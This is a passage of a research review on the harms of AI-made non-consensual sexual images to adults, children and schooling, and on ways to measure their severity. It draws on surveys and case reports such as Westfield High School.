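Denial also works only if people accept it. Taylor said that some people believed she had started selling sexual content. Even viewers who suspect a fake may think less of the person in it. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* describes research in which American and Dutch participants watched fabricated videos of politicians. Their opinion of the politicians fell even though they correctly suspected that the videos were fake, and it fell most among the politicians' own supporters. The videos were political, not sexual, so this is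 only indirect evidence. George (2024) similarly argues, writing about defamation law, that knowing a deepfake is fake does little to undo the damage to a reputation. Denial may become easier as the public gets used to fakes, but more realistic fakes will make it harder.

Victims always know that the image is fake, but Fisher (2026), in *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm*, argues that this knowledge does not remove their distress. Philosophers call an emotion "recalcitrant" when it persists against what a person believes, such as the terror someone feels looking down from a tall building even though they know they are safe. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, told the BBC that she found an undressed image of herself very difficult to look at, even though she knew that AI had made it.

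Fisher explains how an image known to be fake can hurt, but not how much. A person behind a safety barrier may be frightened, but less so than someone about to fall. To show how severe the effects can be, Fisher cites research on people whose nude or sexual images had been shared, which leaves open whether fake images hurt as much as real ones.

The public doesn't see fakeness as much of an excuse. Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, surveyed a representative sample of American adults. Labelling a non-sexual deepfake as fictional made it seem substantially less wrong, but labelling a pornographic one did not. In a follow-up study, people judged making and spreading deepfake pornography to be as harmful as spreading real intimate images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. This suggests people object to something other than deception. But respondents were judging as onlookers,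 and the result about labels concerns wrongfulness rather than harm, since people can consider an act very wrong without thinking the victim suffered much from it.

The most direct test would be to give the same clinical measure, such as a standard questionnaire for depression or post-traumatic stress, to people depicted in fakes and to people whose real images were shared. The comparison would need to account for who the perpetrator was, how far the image had spread and what other abuse had taken place. Searches of PubMed and arXiv found no such study, though one may exist elsewhere. Researchers have compared victims of other image-based sexual abuse with non-victims. Umbach and colleagues cite a study by Gassó and others in which women whose images had been shared were more than twice as likely as other women to show depression and anxiety. They also cite one by Ruvalcaba and Eaton, which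 found lower psychological wellbeing among female victims than among female non-victims, but no such difference among men.

Without such a study, the best guess is that the difference in harm depends on whether the audience believes the image is real. If people believe a fake, it should damage the victim's reputation about as much as a real picture would, and the victim also has to try to disprove it. If everybody knows it is fake, much of that damage may disappear, but the humiliation may remain. An edit that Grok posts in public is close to the second case because the reply shows where the image came from, but anybody can copy the picture and post it elsewhere without that context. A developer therefore has little basis for treating a realistic fake as a minor harm just because it is fake.

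### Images that nobody shares

Most people object to a sexual fake of themselves even if it stays private. In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 315 American adults to imagine that somebody had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. The scenarios differed in what the video showed, who made it and why. Respondents objected least to a sexual video when an intimate partner had made it for sexual pleasure, and even then 82 per cent called its creation unacceptable. Across all the scenarios, they judged sharing a video worse than making it. One respondent thought a partner's sexual video was acceptable as long as it stayed private, while others felt that a fake violated their body.

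Of 154 people who considered a partner secretly making a sexual fake, none thought it totally acceptable, but 116 thought it totally acceptable for partners to create genuine intimate images with consent. Most were therefore not objecting to intimate images as such. However, these are opinions about an imagined case, and people who disapprove of something would not necessarily suffer from it.

People who had themselves experienced image-based sexual abuse (IBSA) were divided. Some respondents in the YouGov survey were untroubled because the images had never circulated, but a Polish woman was terrified that other people would see the material. One plausible reason for the difference is how much the victim trusts the person who has the image. Ashanti wanted to be certain that hers was gone, but nobody could assure her that it was.

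An image may also not stay private for long. All ten perpetrators whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed had both made and shared images. Such a small sample can't show how often this happens, and people who keep their images to themselves may be less likely to volunteer for an interview. But a developer deciding whether to carry out an edit can't know whether the user will share the result.

### Victims who never find out

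People who never learn that an image of them exists can't be distressed by it. They are missing from surveys of harm, as they are from the prevalence figures.

Victims who don't know about the images can still suffer consequences. Taylor learned of the fake account when messages reached her at work. Until then, anyone who came across it could draw conclusions about her that she had no chance to correct. A person who never found out could lose a friend or a job offer without learning why. This harm would be difficult to measure, because researchers would have to identify victims and follow their lives without telling them about the images.

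If the maker keeps the image secret for good, even these consequences don't occur, and whether the person has still been wronged is a moral question that researchers cannot answer with a survey. But a maker cannot be sure of keeping it secret. Poppy learned of hers when a stranger emailed her a link to the website where somebody had posted it. Döring and Le quote an online post by somebody who discovered that their boyfriend was making deepfake pornography of the poster's friends and family. Those friends and relatives could then learn of it too, even if he never meant to show anyone the images.

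## What harm does it do to children and teenagers?

Children and teenagers report shame, fear, bullying and, in some cases, suicidal thoughts after other people share sexual images of them. As with adults, most of the research concerns real images. Most young people expect fakes to do harm too, and many who have never appeared in one worry that they might. There are good reasons to think NSII harms minors more than adults, but researchers have tested few of those reasons directly.

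### Twelve studies of young people

Hellevik, Haugen and Överlien (2025), in *Outcomes of image-based sexual abuse among young people*, reviewed research on how this abuse affects people aged 10 to 24. They judged 15 papers relevant and kept the 12 that passed a quality check. Ten are qualitative studies, mostly using interviews; one is a survey, and one combines qualitative and survey methods. All appeared between 2017 and 2022.

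Six of the studies reported shock and fear, including fear that it would happen again, and four reported shame. Two found depression and two found anxiety. A single American study of 17 people reported post-traumatic stress and panic attacks, and an analysis of 157 online posts by young Danes found suicidal thoughts. The number of studies reporting a reaction doesn't show how common it is among victims.

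Bullying was the most frequent social consequence, reported in four studies, followed by harassment and shaming. Other pupils often blamed a girl for taking the picture, even when a boy had shared it without her consent. Boys whose pictures were shared were more likely to get friendly teasing or praise. A Belgian study found that some groups of friends moved on quickly and did not punish the victim.

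The 12 papers provide a little less evidence than it may seem. One is about receiving unsolicited sexual pictures and another is about bystanders, and both are among the six that reported shock and fear. Two more seem to draw on the same 106 pupils in New Zealand. In at least two studies, all the participants were already adults.

The review also says little directly about AI-made images. Its newest studies date from 2022, when capable image generators were just becoming widely available, and Hellevik and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not reflect recent technology. Their definition of IBSA covers taking, sharing and threatening to share images, but does not mention fabricating them.

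The older studies also differ in that the victims had often taken the picture themselves, and some of their distress was regret or self-blame about having done so. A girl whose classmate makes a fake from her school photograph has no such decision to regret, so she may blame herself less, although classmates who think the picture is real could still blame her. The finding that victims fear who has seen an image probably applies to fakes as well, because that fear depends less on where the image came from.

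### Depression and the problem of cause

Sciacca, Mazzone and colleagues (2023), in *Nonconsensual Dissemination of Sexual Images Among Adolescents*, surveyed 728 pupils aged 12 to 19 at five Swedish schools in 2019 and 2020. Forty-five pupils said somebody had shared a sexual image of them without permission. The survey also measured self-esteem and symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks.

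After allowing for age, gender and sexual orientation, the researchers found more depression among pupils whose images had been shared. The link was small. Depression was scored from 1 to 3, and each step up a four-point scale of how often images had been shared, from "never" to "many times", appears to have gone with an increase of 0.16 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27). By comparison, girls scored 0.40 higher than boys. Image sharing explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in scores, but an experience that few pupils have had cannot explain much of the variation among all of them, even if it affects those few badly.

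Victims also had slightly lower self-esteem, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the same three characteristics. Sciacca and colleagues point out that, with only 45 victims, the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

Even the link with depression does not show that sharing the images caused the depression. The researchers questioned each pupil only once, so they could not tell which came first. A pupil who is already depressed may be more likely to send pictures in search of approval, or may be an easier target for classmates. Something else, such as bullying or violence at home, could also lead to both.

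This last possibility is serious. Mitchell, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 28 about their childhoods. Those who had kept an incident of image-based abuse to themselves had experienced, on average, 3.75 of eight other kinds of mistreatment, such as physical abuse and exclusion by other children. Some of them might have become depressed even without the image. A study that measured depression before and after the abuse would help separate these explanations. One of them is weaker for fakes, because a person can appear in a fake without having sent anyone a picture.

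A UNICEF report on online sexual abuse and exploitation of all kinds found much larger differences. According to Global Issues' *UNICEF Report Underscores Rising Rates of Tech-Facilitated Sexual Abuse Targeting Children* (2026), victims were about four times as likely as other children to report self-harm, suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and high anxiety. In Mexico and North Macedonia, the risk of suicidal thoughts was about eight times as high. Other abuse in these children's lives may explain part of these differences, though probably not all. The figures do not separate victims of fakes from victims of grooming or other online abuse.

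Psychiatric News' *Teens Coerced Into Sharing Sexual Images Experience Significant Harm* describes a study with a better comparison group. It covered 1,886 requests for sexual images that came with threats or strong pressure, and found that adolescents who gave in had worse mental health than those who refused. Since both groups had faced coercion, being targeted cannot by itself explain the difference. But those who gave in may have faced worse threats or already been more vulnerable.

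### Young victims of fakes

The evidence on symptoms in young victims of fakes is much weaker. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) concluded in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that it was not yet clear whether such material would cause distinct patterns of trauma. Common Sense Media, citing a report by the Children's Commissioner for England, lists anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts among victims of AI-made imagery, but does not say how common they were.

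Clinicians expect the harm to be serious, though the two sources cited here offer reasonable judgements rather than measurements. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *The impact of deepfakes, synthetic pornography & virtual child sexual abuse material* warns of humiliation, self-blame and, in some cases, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. In *Technology‐Facilitated Sexual Abuse and Exploitation of Children Is Everyone's Problem*, Tully, McLean and Rowse (2025) write that a child who is recognisable in a deepfake may suffer the same trauma as a child in a real abuse image.

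Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026), in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, asked 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 whether AI had played a part in their abuse. About 30 said it had played a part in the sharing of their sexual images. The survey did not measure symptoms, and even if it had, 30 people would have been too few for a reliable comparison. UNICEF's surveys of about 11,000 children probably include well over a hundred who reported deepfakes. If UNICEF also asked those children about self-harm, it could publish their results separately.

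Blackmail is probably the clearest way a fake can lead to severe harm. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite an analysis of reports of children being blackmailed for money with sexual images. Of the reports in which the perpetrator's tactics could be identified, 11 per cent involved fabricated images. Perpetrators may also demand real sexual images, so a fake can lead to further abuse. Research has linked sexual extortion of minors to anxiety and suicidal thoughts, and in some cases to suicide. The effects probably depend more on the threat than on how the perpetrator got the picture, but this is an inference.

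Offenders also use AI to make new images of children whose abuse has already been recorded. Ó Ciardha and colleagues consider it almost certain that the known effects of circulating abuse images, such as post-traumatic symptoms and shame, will persist when offenders multiply or alter the material. They also suggest that new images could distort survivors' memories of what happened, but this remains a hypothesis.

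### What teenagers think about fakes

In Thorn's survey, 84 per cent of respondents aged 13 to 20 believed that deepfake nudes harm the person shown. The reasons they gave most often were the emotional effects (31 per cent), damage to the person's reputation (30 per cent) and viewers not being able to tell that the image was fake (25 per cent). One 19-year-old thought deepfakes affected people in the same way as leaked nudes.

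The other 16 per cent thought that deepfake nudes did no harm or that it depended on the situation. A 16-year-old girl said the panic would disappear once everybody knew the picture was fake. When Thorn asked this group what would make them more likely to see harm, 40 per cent chose viewers believing that the image was real, and about a third chose not being able to remove it from the internet. So the disagreement is partly about whether viewers would believe the image is real, which also seems to affect how much a fake harms an adult.

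Most of these respondents had never been victims, and only 41 per cent had heard the term "deepfake nudes", so their answers are mainly predictions about how other people would feel.

In the survey by Common Sense Media, 23 per cent of the teenagers who had seen AI-generated sexual content agreed that it was less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt", while 52 per cent disagreed and the rest had no view either way. The 23 per cent may not think the same about fake images of real people, because the statement covered all AI-generated sexual content, including images of invented characters, which 76 per cent of these teenagers had seen. It also compared this content with pornography rather than with leaked photographs of real people.

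Of the same teenagers, 82 per cent thought that making such content of somebody without permission should be illegal. At least 5 per cent must therefore have agreed with both statements, and the overlap may be much larger. Someone could sensibly hold both views if they think that a fake of a classmate hurts somebody and a fictional image does not.

### Teenagers who have never appeared in a fake

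Common Sense Media found that 67 per cent of American teenagers worried about appearing in a deepfake without their consent. Only about 5 per cent had seen AI-generated sexual content of themselves, so nearly all of the worried teenagers were not known victims. Of those who worried, 38 per cent said they were more careful about what they posted (about 25 per cent of all teenagers), 30 per cent had made their accounts private, 23 per cent posted pictures of themselves less often, and 9 per cent had deleted accounts (about 6 per cent of all teenagers).

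The 67 per cent includes mild worry, because "somewhat" was the lowest answer above "not worried at all". Cubitt and colleagues found that 33.9 per cent of Australian teenagers were at least moderately worried about AI being used to fake an image of them or somebody they cared about, and about one in seven were very or extremely worried. The 33.9 per cent excludes those who were "a little bit worried", and the question did not specify a sexual image.

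In one survey, American girls worried more than boys (71 against 62 per cent), although boys were more likely to have seen fakes of themselves. This is possibly because girls expect other people to treat them worse if a fake of them appears. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly suggests that women's greater concern may reflect awareness of their vulnerability, which would mean that the technology affects even people who haven't been targeted.

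Some of this caution would be sensible even without deepfakes, and a survey can't measure how much teenagers miss by posting less. But the burden falls on people who have done nothing wrong, and the precautions give limited protection. For example, making an account private does not keep out a classmate who already follows it.

Fakes can also hurt children who know nothing about them. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe how investigators spend time working out whether an image shows a real child, which can delay help for children suffering abuse.

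### Why many victims tell nobody

Thorn's survey included 82 young people who said that somebody had made a deepfake nude of them. Thorn reports that 84 per cent of them sought support, but it counts blocking or reporting the person responsible as seeking support. Only 57 per cent sought support offline, for example from a parent, a friend, the school or the police. Among teenage victims, 48 per cent told a parent or another trusted relative, whereas 72 per cent of teenagers who had not been victims expected that they would tell a parent or trusted adult. The group of victims is small, but the gap is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance alone.

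The reasons for telling no one are clearest in the survey by Mitchell and colleagues, whose respondents had not disclosed 60.8 per cent of the incidents they experienced before turning 18. For these undisclosed incidents, the most common reasons were fear of getting into trouble with their family (53.9 per cent) and embarrassment (52.9 per cent). Other common reasons were thinking they could handle it themselves (45.2 per cent), fear of losing their phone (41.9 per cent) and believing that nobody could help (38.7 per cent). The researchers recruited through social media and deliberately sought people with such experiences, so the percentages do not represent young Americans in general.

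The survey included digitally altered images but gave no separate results for them. The closest category is images that somebody took or made without consent, with 153 undisclosed incidents. Fear of losing the phone was less common for these, at 27.5 per cent, perhaps because the victims had not sent anybody a picture. The belief that nobody could help was more common, at 54.9 per cent. Fakes may follow the same pattern, since victims have not sent a picture that they would have to admit to, but may not know how anyone could remove the fake.

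Some young people keep quiet because they don't think anything serious has happened. In the American survey, respondents gave this as a reason for 36.9 per cent of the incidents they had not disclosed. *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* (2026) cites a Spanish study in which very few of the young people who said somebody had made AI nudes of them considered this abusive or illegal. Some may be right that it did them little harm, but others may not know they could ask for help.

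Cubitt and colleagues report that 35.4 per cent of Australian victims of online sexual abuse told no other person. But they also write that only 18.9 per cent of those who told an AI also told a person, which would put the share who told no other person at about 44 per cent. Of the victims who disclosed the abuse at all, 18.7 per cent told an AI such as ChatGPT and 13.2 per cent told an authority such as a teacher or the police. The share of victims who told nobody looks lower than in the American survey partly because the American survey counted incidents. A victim who told someone about one incident but not about four others would add four undisclosed incidents to the American total, but would probably count as having told someone in the Australian survey.

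Police and school records therefore miss many young victims. Tully and colleagues advise adults to ask children directly about bad experiences online and not to threaten to take away their devices. This advice fits the reasons young people give for keeping quiet.

### Do minors suffer more than adults?

Existing surveys can't be used to determine whether minors suffer more than adults, because the two groups were asked different questions. The argument that minors suffer more is based mainly on their peer groups, stage of development and dependence on adults.

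There is direct evidence that other pupils make the harm worse. Several of the studies that Hellevik and colleagues reviewed found bullying, and two found that friends had excluded the victim. Victims also tend to know one another. Of the Australian teenagers who said a friend had experienced online sexual abuse, 39.7 per cent had experienced it themselves, compared with 14.9 per cent of all respondents. Facing classmates every day may do more harm than facing colleagues, but this is an inference, and adult victims also describe humiliation at work.

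The developmental argument is that abuse during adolescence can disrupt a person's sense of identity and trust in others. Hellevik and colleagues support this with research on other kinds of abuse. Sciacca and colleagues expected image sharing to damage teenagers' self-esteem because teenagers care so much about being liked. Their survey did not confirm this, but it was too small to rule it out. Applying the developmental argument to fakes is still an inference.

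Researchers have partly measured minors' dependence on adults. Many minors do not ask for help because they fear their parents' reactions or losing their phone, which most adults do not have to worry about. It is less certain that telling somebody sooner reduces the harm, because that depends on how the person responds. Children can do some things without a parent, such as using Take It Down, an anonymous service that Tully and colleagues recommend for preventing the spread of sexual images online. But they will usually need an adult's help to stop classmates from bullying them.

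## What does it do to schooling?

About one in eight American high school students heard of NSII involving someone linked to their school in the 2024–25 school year. Individual cases show that a girl depicted in such images can end up in class with the boys who made them, or be expelled herself. How much incidents usually affect victims' attendance and grades is unknown, because the school surveys asked what people had heard about, not what happened to the victims' education.

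### How often schools encounter it

The most useful figures come from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights non-profit. For *Survey Research on Student, Teacher, and Parent Experiences* (2024), the center asked students whether, in the last school year, they had heard about deepfakes "meant to look or sound like someone associated with your school" that people had shared without that person's permission. Students who had could then specify that a deepfake was sexually explicit or intimate. *Hand in Hand* reports a second round. Both surveys ran online between June and August, the first in 2024 and the second in 2025.

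| Who had heard of a sexual deepfake linked to the school | 2023–24 school year | 2024–25 school year |
|---|---|---|
| Students in grades 9–12 | 15% of 1,316 | 12% of 1,030 |
| Teachers of grades 6–12 | 11% of 1,006 | 8% of 806 |
| Parents of children in grades 6–12 | 7% of 1,028 | 10% of 1,018 |

These figures measure how many people had heard of a case, not how many were victims. Hundreds of students may have heard about the same image, which could show a teacher or a parent, and fake audio also counted. *In Deep Trouble* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024) multiplies the 15 per cent by national enrolment to estimate that 2.30 million high school students had heard of a case, but far fewer will have appeared in one.

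The 12 per cent is also not the share of schools with an incident. If everybody at an affected school hears about the incident, about 12 per cent of students attend such a school, but if only a quarter hear, 48 per cent do. False rumours would make the true share lower, but students at affected schools who heard nothing make it higher, probably by more.

News coverage suggests far fewer incidents than the survey does. Common Sense Media refers to documented incidents in dozens of American schools. Even 90 schools with 2,000 students each would have only 180,000 students, whereas 12 per cent of the country's public high school students is about 1.8 million. Unless most of the survey answers are wrong, most incidents never reach the press.

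It isn't clear whether the problem grew between the two surveys. The figures for students and teachers fell, while the figure for parents rose. Each change would be slightly larger than chance usually produces in simple random samples, but these samples used quotas and weighting, so the real uncertainty is greater. Parents may just have become more aware of the issue.

Almost one in four secondary teachers surveyed in England said that a pupil at their school had created an AI-generated sexual image of a classmate, according to Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images*. That is much higher than the 8 per cent of American teachers, but the American question covered one school year, while the English question, as reported, had no time limit. This difference could explain some of the gap, as could growth in the abuse since 2025.

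Other surveys of school staff measure concern or preparedness. In September 2024 the research centre of a trade newspaper surveyed more than 1,100 American teachers, principals and district leaders. Education Week (2024) reports that more than half were at least somewhat concerned about students making deepfakes of their peers or educators, a category that includes non-sexual deepfakes. Banerji (2026) introduces data from a newer survey by the same centre in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*, and writes that many educators are not well versed in the risk.

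### How an incident could damage education

The victim and the maker often attend the same school. Of the 202 students in the 2024 survey who had heard of a sexual deepfake, 79 per cent said that it showed a student and 74 per cent said that a student had shared it. In Thorn's survey, more than half of the few respondents who had made such images had shared them with friends or people at their school (Banerji, 2025, *More Teens Than You Think Have Been ‘Deepfake’ Targets*). Neither survey covered whether the victim and the maker had lessons together. The evidence of what sharing lessons is like comes from individual cases such as Westfield, described below.

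Some victims may well stay at home to avoid these classmates. In interviews, young people whose real images had circulated described bullying and exclusion by friends, which give a pupil reasons to avoid school. But this is an inference, as the American school surveys have no figures on such absences.

The claim that grades fall has a similar basis. Laird and colleagues list lower achievement among the consequences of trauma, along with behaviour that gets pupils into trouble and "school pushout". Pushout refers to punishments that exclude pupils from class and often drive them out of school. Their surveys measured none of these. A pupil who is anxious or sleeping badly will probably learn less, but the loss could be over in a week or last long enough to affect her final exams.

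The Louisiana expulsion is a single documented case of a change of school, and there are no figures on how many families choose to move a victim to another school. Evidence that victims withdraw from activities is weaker still. Some teenagers post fewer pictures of themselves because they worry about deepfakes, but that doesn't show that victims give up sport or drama.

Hearing about a case may also affect other students. In the 2024 survey, 57 per cent of students who had heard of real or fake intimate images circulating at school were concerned about their privacy, compared with 46 per cent of the rest. This is weak evidence because the question was about data that the school collects and stores, and because students who worry about privacy may pay more attention to such stories.

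### Westfield High School, New Jersey

In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School used a nudification app to make explicit images of more than 30 girls there, taking their faces from social media photos. According to Common Sense Media's summary of press reports, only one of the boys received a temporary suspension, and girls described feeling humiliated while still having to attend classes with the boys responsible.

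The response therefore left much of the problem unsolved. A suspension gives victims some relief, but only until the boy returns. A school may also lack the evidence to punish everyone it suspects, but it can still keep pupils apart without deciding who is guilty, for example by changing timetables. Laird and colleagues recommend offering victims such changes where possible. With more than 30 victims, moving the few boys is likely to be more practical than moving the girls, and no victim has to give up a course or a group of friends.

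The case is good evidence that victims can find the shared classroom distressing, but it can't show how much schooling they lost or whether a stricter response would have helped.

### A middle school in Louisiana

A Louisiana middle school expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy she had accused of using AI to make nude images of her and her friends. Common Sense Media describes her as a victim of such images.

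In this case, the girl lost schooling because the school expelled her. The school had to respond to the fight, whatever had provoked it, and an accusation is not proof that the boy made the images. But expulsion was a very heavy penalty for a child who was herself a victim, and it added to whatever harm the images had already done to her. It may also discourage other victims at the school from coming forward, although this is speculation.

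The case also suggests that school records can hide this harm. A discipline file could list the girl only as a pupil who got into a fight. Researchers using such files to count NSII victims would then miss her, and those studying expulsions would not see the connection with the images.

### Punishment and support

When schools catch a student, they often respond severely. Of the teachers in the 2024 survey who knew of a sexual deepfake, 71 per cent said a student had faced expulsion, a suspension of more than three days or referral to the police. The 2025 figure was 59 per cent, but it comes from 37 teachers and has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so it doesn't show that schools have become more lenient. Both figures probably overstate the usual severity, because teachers are more likely to hear about a case that ends in an expulsion than one that ends in a quiet conversation.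 One in ten students who had heard of a case in 2024 said the school never caught the person who shared the image.

Long suspensions and expulsions also damage the maker's education. This harm may be justified to protect the victim, but there is little evidence on what these punishments achieve. In the 2025 survey, 80 per cent of students thought criminal penalties would be effective at preventing this behaviour, and 65 per cent said the same of mandatory counselling, but these are opinions and don't show whether either measure deters anyone.

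Support for victims is less common. In 2024, only 10 per cent of students said their school had provided resources to help victims get counselling, and only 10 per cent said it had done so for getting images removed. Some students may not know what their school offers until they need it. By 2025, 27 per cent of teachers reported that their school had provided at least one kind of help with reporting or removal, which the Center for Democracy & Technology describes as growth. But over the same period, the share of teachers who had received a policy on sexual deepfakes fell from 28 to 21 per cent.

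Laird and colleagues conclude that schools tend to act only after an incident. In their survey, 54 per cent of teachers who knew of an incident had received a policy, compared with 25 per cent of other teachers. The conclusion is probably partly right, but the gap could also exist because teachers are more likely to hear about a case when their school has discussed the subject.

A school can't help a victim it doesn't know about. Only 13 per cent of the teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey would be comfortable talking to a school counsellor or teacher about disturbing AI-generated content, compared with 42 per cent for a parent or guardian. In the 2025 school survey, 11 per cent of students said their school had explained whom to tell about a sexual deepfake. In 2024, 29 per cent of LGBTQ+ students thought their school had an effective way to help victims, compared with 41 per cent of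 other students.

*Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?* (Banerji, 2026) describes an Illinois high school that has simplified reporting by having one associate principal handle these reports. The school also holds "reentry meetings", where a suspended student and those affected talk before they share a classroom again. Such a meeting at least addresses the situation the Westfield girls described, but it could make things worse for a victim who doesn't want to face the boy, so attending should be her choice. The article presents these measures as the principal's practice and reports no results.

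### Teachers as witnesses and targets

In the 2024 survey, 72 per cent of teachers thought fake and real intimate images equally harmful to the person shown, 11 per cent thought fakes more harmful and 9 per cent thought real images more harmful. Among students, 83 per cent agreed that sharing a fake is as damaging as sharing a real image. Both results measure opinions about harm rather than what happened to victims. They aren't directly comparable because teachers chose between several statements, while students agreed or disagreed with one, and people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey offers.

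Teachers are also targets. Of the 103 American teachers who had heard of a sexual deepfake at their school, 43 per cent said one showed a teacher, administrator or other member of staff, and 58 per cent said one showed a student. Nearly 5 per cent of all the teachers surveyed had therefore heard of a case involving staff. In England, one in ten teachers knew a colleague who had been targeted, according to Schools Week.

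The survey doesn't establish Laird and colleagues' inference that teachers are nearly as likely as students to appear in these images. Teachers probably hear more about cases involving colleagues than about cases involving students. The question also did not count victims, so an incident with 30 girls and an incident with one teacher would each add one answer. Schools have far fewer teachers than students, so similar numbers of incidents could mean a higher risk for each teacher than for each student.

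A teacher may have to keep teaching the pupil who made the image, in front of a class that has seen it. This could affect everybody's lessons, especially if the teacher takes sick leave or resigns. But the surveys covered only whether such images existed, so the effect on teaching is as uncertain as the effect on victims' grades.

### How to measure the lost schooling

The main missing evidence is a comparison of victims' attendance and grades with those of similar pupils. Victims' records alone would not show how much an incident affected their schooling, because a girl who misses ten days afterwards might have missed eight anyway.

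An education authority could identify pupils who reported NSII and, with consent, link those reports to school records from the year before and the two years after. It would match each victim with pupils of the same age and sex who had similar grades, attendance and disciplinary records beforehand, and whose schools had no known incident. The effect would be the change in the victims' results minus the change in the matched pupils' results. Classmates who did not appear in the images should be studied as a separate group, not used as the comparison, because the incident may have disrupted their schooling too. Adding a group of pupils whose real images had circulated would help show whether fakes do less damage.

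The study would not have to be enormous. If days absent per year have a standard deviation of ten, about 175 victims and 175 matched pupils would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of three days. It would need more pupils if many victims came from the same few schools, because a flu outbreak or a new head teacher could change absences across a whole school. The Westfield girls alone would therefore not be enough.

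Relying on reports would leave out victims who tell nobody and would probably include too many severe cases. A confidential survey of randomly selected pupils, linked to the same records, would partly solve this. If 3 to 7 per cent of teenagers have appeared in such images, finding 175 victims would require surveying about 2,500 to 5,800 pupils.

Researchers could use the same records to test which school responses work. They could randomly choose some schools to receive training first on whom to tell, how to separate the pupils involved and how to get images removed. They would then compare victims' attendance in those schools with victims' attendance in schools still waiting. The training might encourage more victims to come forward, including some with milder cases, so researchers would also need the confidential survey to make a fair comparison.

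## How can severity be measured?

Nobody seems to have built a tested scale for the severity of different kinds of NSII. The available substitutes are symptom questionnaires, the public's ratings of described cases, sentencing guidelines, and estimates of financial costs or lost health. The public's ratings are the most useful for comparing one kind of image with another, but raters see less harm to some victims than to others.

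A developer that wants to be strictest about the worst edits needs at least to know which edits are worst. Ideally it would also know how much worse one edit is than another, but that is much harder to establish.

### Symptom questionnaires

Researchers can give the same questionnaire about depression or post-traumatic stress to victims and non-victims, and treat the difference in average scores as a measure of severity. The Swedish school survey by Sciacca and colleagues used roughly this method. Unlike the alternatives, it directly measures how victims are doing.

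Questionnaires written specifically for online sexual abuse are of limited help. Pak, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 319 studies in *Measuring Technology-Facilitated Sexual Violence and Abuse* (2026) and found 218 different measures. Thirty covered IBSA, and researchers had validated only six of these by checking that the questions gave consistent answers and measured what they were supposed to.

Hardly any of these questionnaires measure harm. Pak and colleagues classify 25 of the 30 IBSA measures as covering behaviour (typically what respondents have done or had done to them), four as covering attitudes and one as covering motives. The most widely used of the six validated measures is about myths, such as the belief that people who send a partner a nude picture are responsible if it ends up online. The review also found that existing measures leave out abuse involving AI.

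A count of incidents is a poor measure of severity, because a man whose friends have made five joke pictures of him would score higher than a woman who is being blackmailed with one picture.

General questionnaires about depression or trauma avoid that problem, but an average for all victims doesn't show which images did the most damage. Researchers would also have to ask what the image showed, who made it and who saw it. Detecting a fairly small difference between two kinds of image, 0.3 standard deviations, would take about 175 victims of each kind, or 875 for five kinds. The ten-country YouGov survey reached about 1,300 people who knew of an altered sexual image of themselves, so a survey of that size would be large enough if the victims were spread fairly evenly across the five kinds.

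Even a good study of this type would miss harms that aren't symptoms, such as a lost job, and victims who never find out.

### Ratings of described cases

In a rating experiment, researchers can change one detail of a case and keep the rest the same, which is almost impossible with real victims. Brigham and colleagues surveyed American adults using 18 scenarios that combined two makers (an intimate partner or a stranger), three kinds of content (the respondent performing a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something) and three purposes (harm, entertainment or sexual pleasure). Each respondent rated the acceptability of three scenarios on a five-point scale.

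Ratings depended heavily on what the video showed. Compared with a video of a sexual act, the odds of a more favourable rating for making the video were 13.4 times as high if it showed someone playing sport and 5.4 times as high if it showed someone saying something. Across all the scenarios, the odds of a more favourable rating were about half as high for sharing the video privately as for making it, and about a quarter as high for posting it publicly.

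The maker's purpose mattered about as much as the content. The odds of a more tolerant response were 18.9 times as high when the purpose was entertainment as when it was harm. Respondents were also more tolerant when the maker was the depicted person's partner rather than a stranger, but not when the partner intended harm. Non-sexual content did not fully excuse a sexual purpose. According to the paper's statistical model, a sport video had about 49 times the odds of a sexual one when the purpose was harm, but only about 4 times when it was sexual pleasure. This makes severity hard for a developer to judge, because it can see the content of an edit but usually has to guess the purpose.

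An odds ratio of 13 describes how far the ratings moved, and the ratings measured acceptability rather than harm. It therefore does not mean that a sexual video is 13 times as harmful.

Fido, Rao and Harper asked about harm directly in *Celebrity status, sex, and variation in psychopathy predicts judgements*. In the second of their two experiments, 364 British adults each read six stories in which somebody made a sexual deepfake of a celebrity, a friend or a stranger, and either kept it or shared it. They rated the harm to the victim and how criminal the act was from 1 to 7. The table averages the results for people attracted to men and people attracted to women, who each made up half the sample.

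| Person depicted | Harm, image kept | Harm, image shared | Criminality, image kept | Criminality, image shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | 4.3 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Friend | 5.4 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Stranger | 5.1 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The severity ranking depends on whether respondents are asked about harm or criminality. They rated a private fake of a friend as more harmful than a shared fake of a celebrity (5.4 against 4.9), but the shared celebrity fake as more criminal (4.9 against 4.1). A developer that based its ranking on public opinion would first have to choose which of these ratings to use. The stories also differed in other ways (the friend, for example, had once kissed the maker), so the figures don't isolate the effect of friendship.

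The largest of these studies, *It's still abuse* by Henry, Beard and Given (2026), surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, Britain and the United States. Respondents found fakes of intimate partners less acceptable than fakes of celebrities, and fakes meant for distribution less acceptable than fakes for personal use. All three studies therefore found that sharing is worse, but their results don't give a simple rule about relationships. This is partly because Brigham and colleagues compared fakes made by partners with fakes made by strangers, while Henry and colleagues compared fakes of partners with fakes of celebrities.

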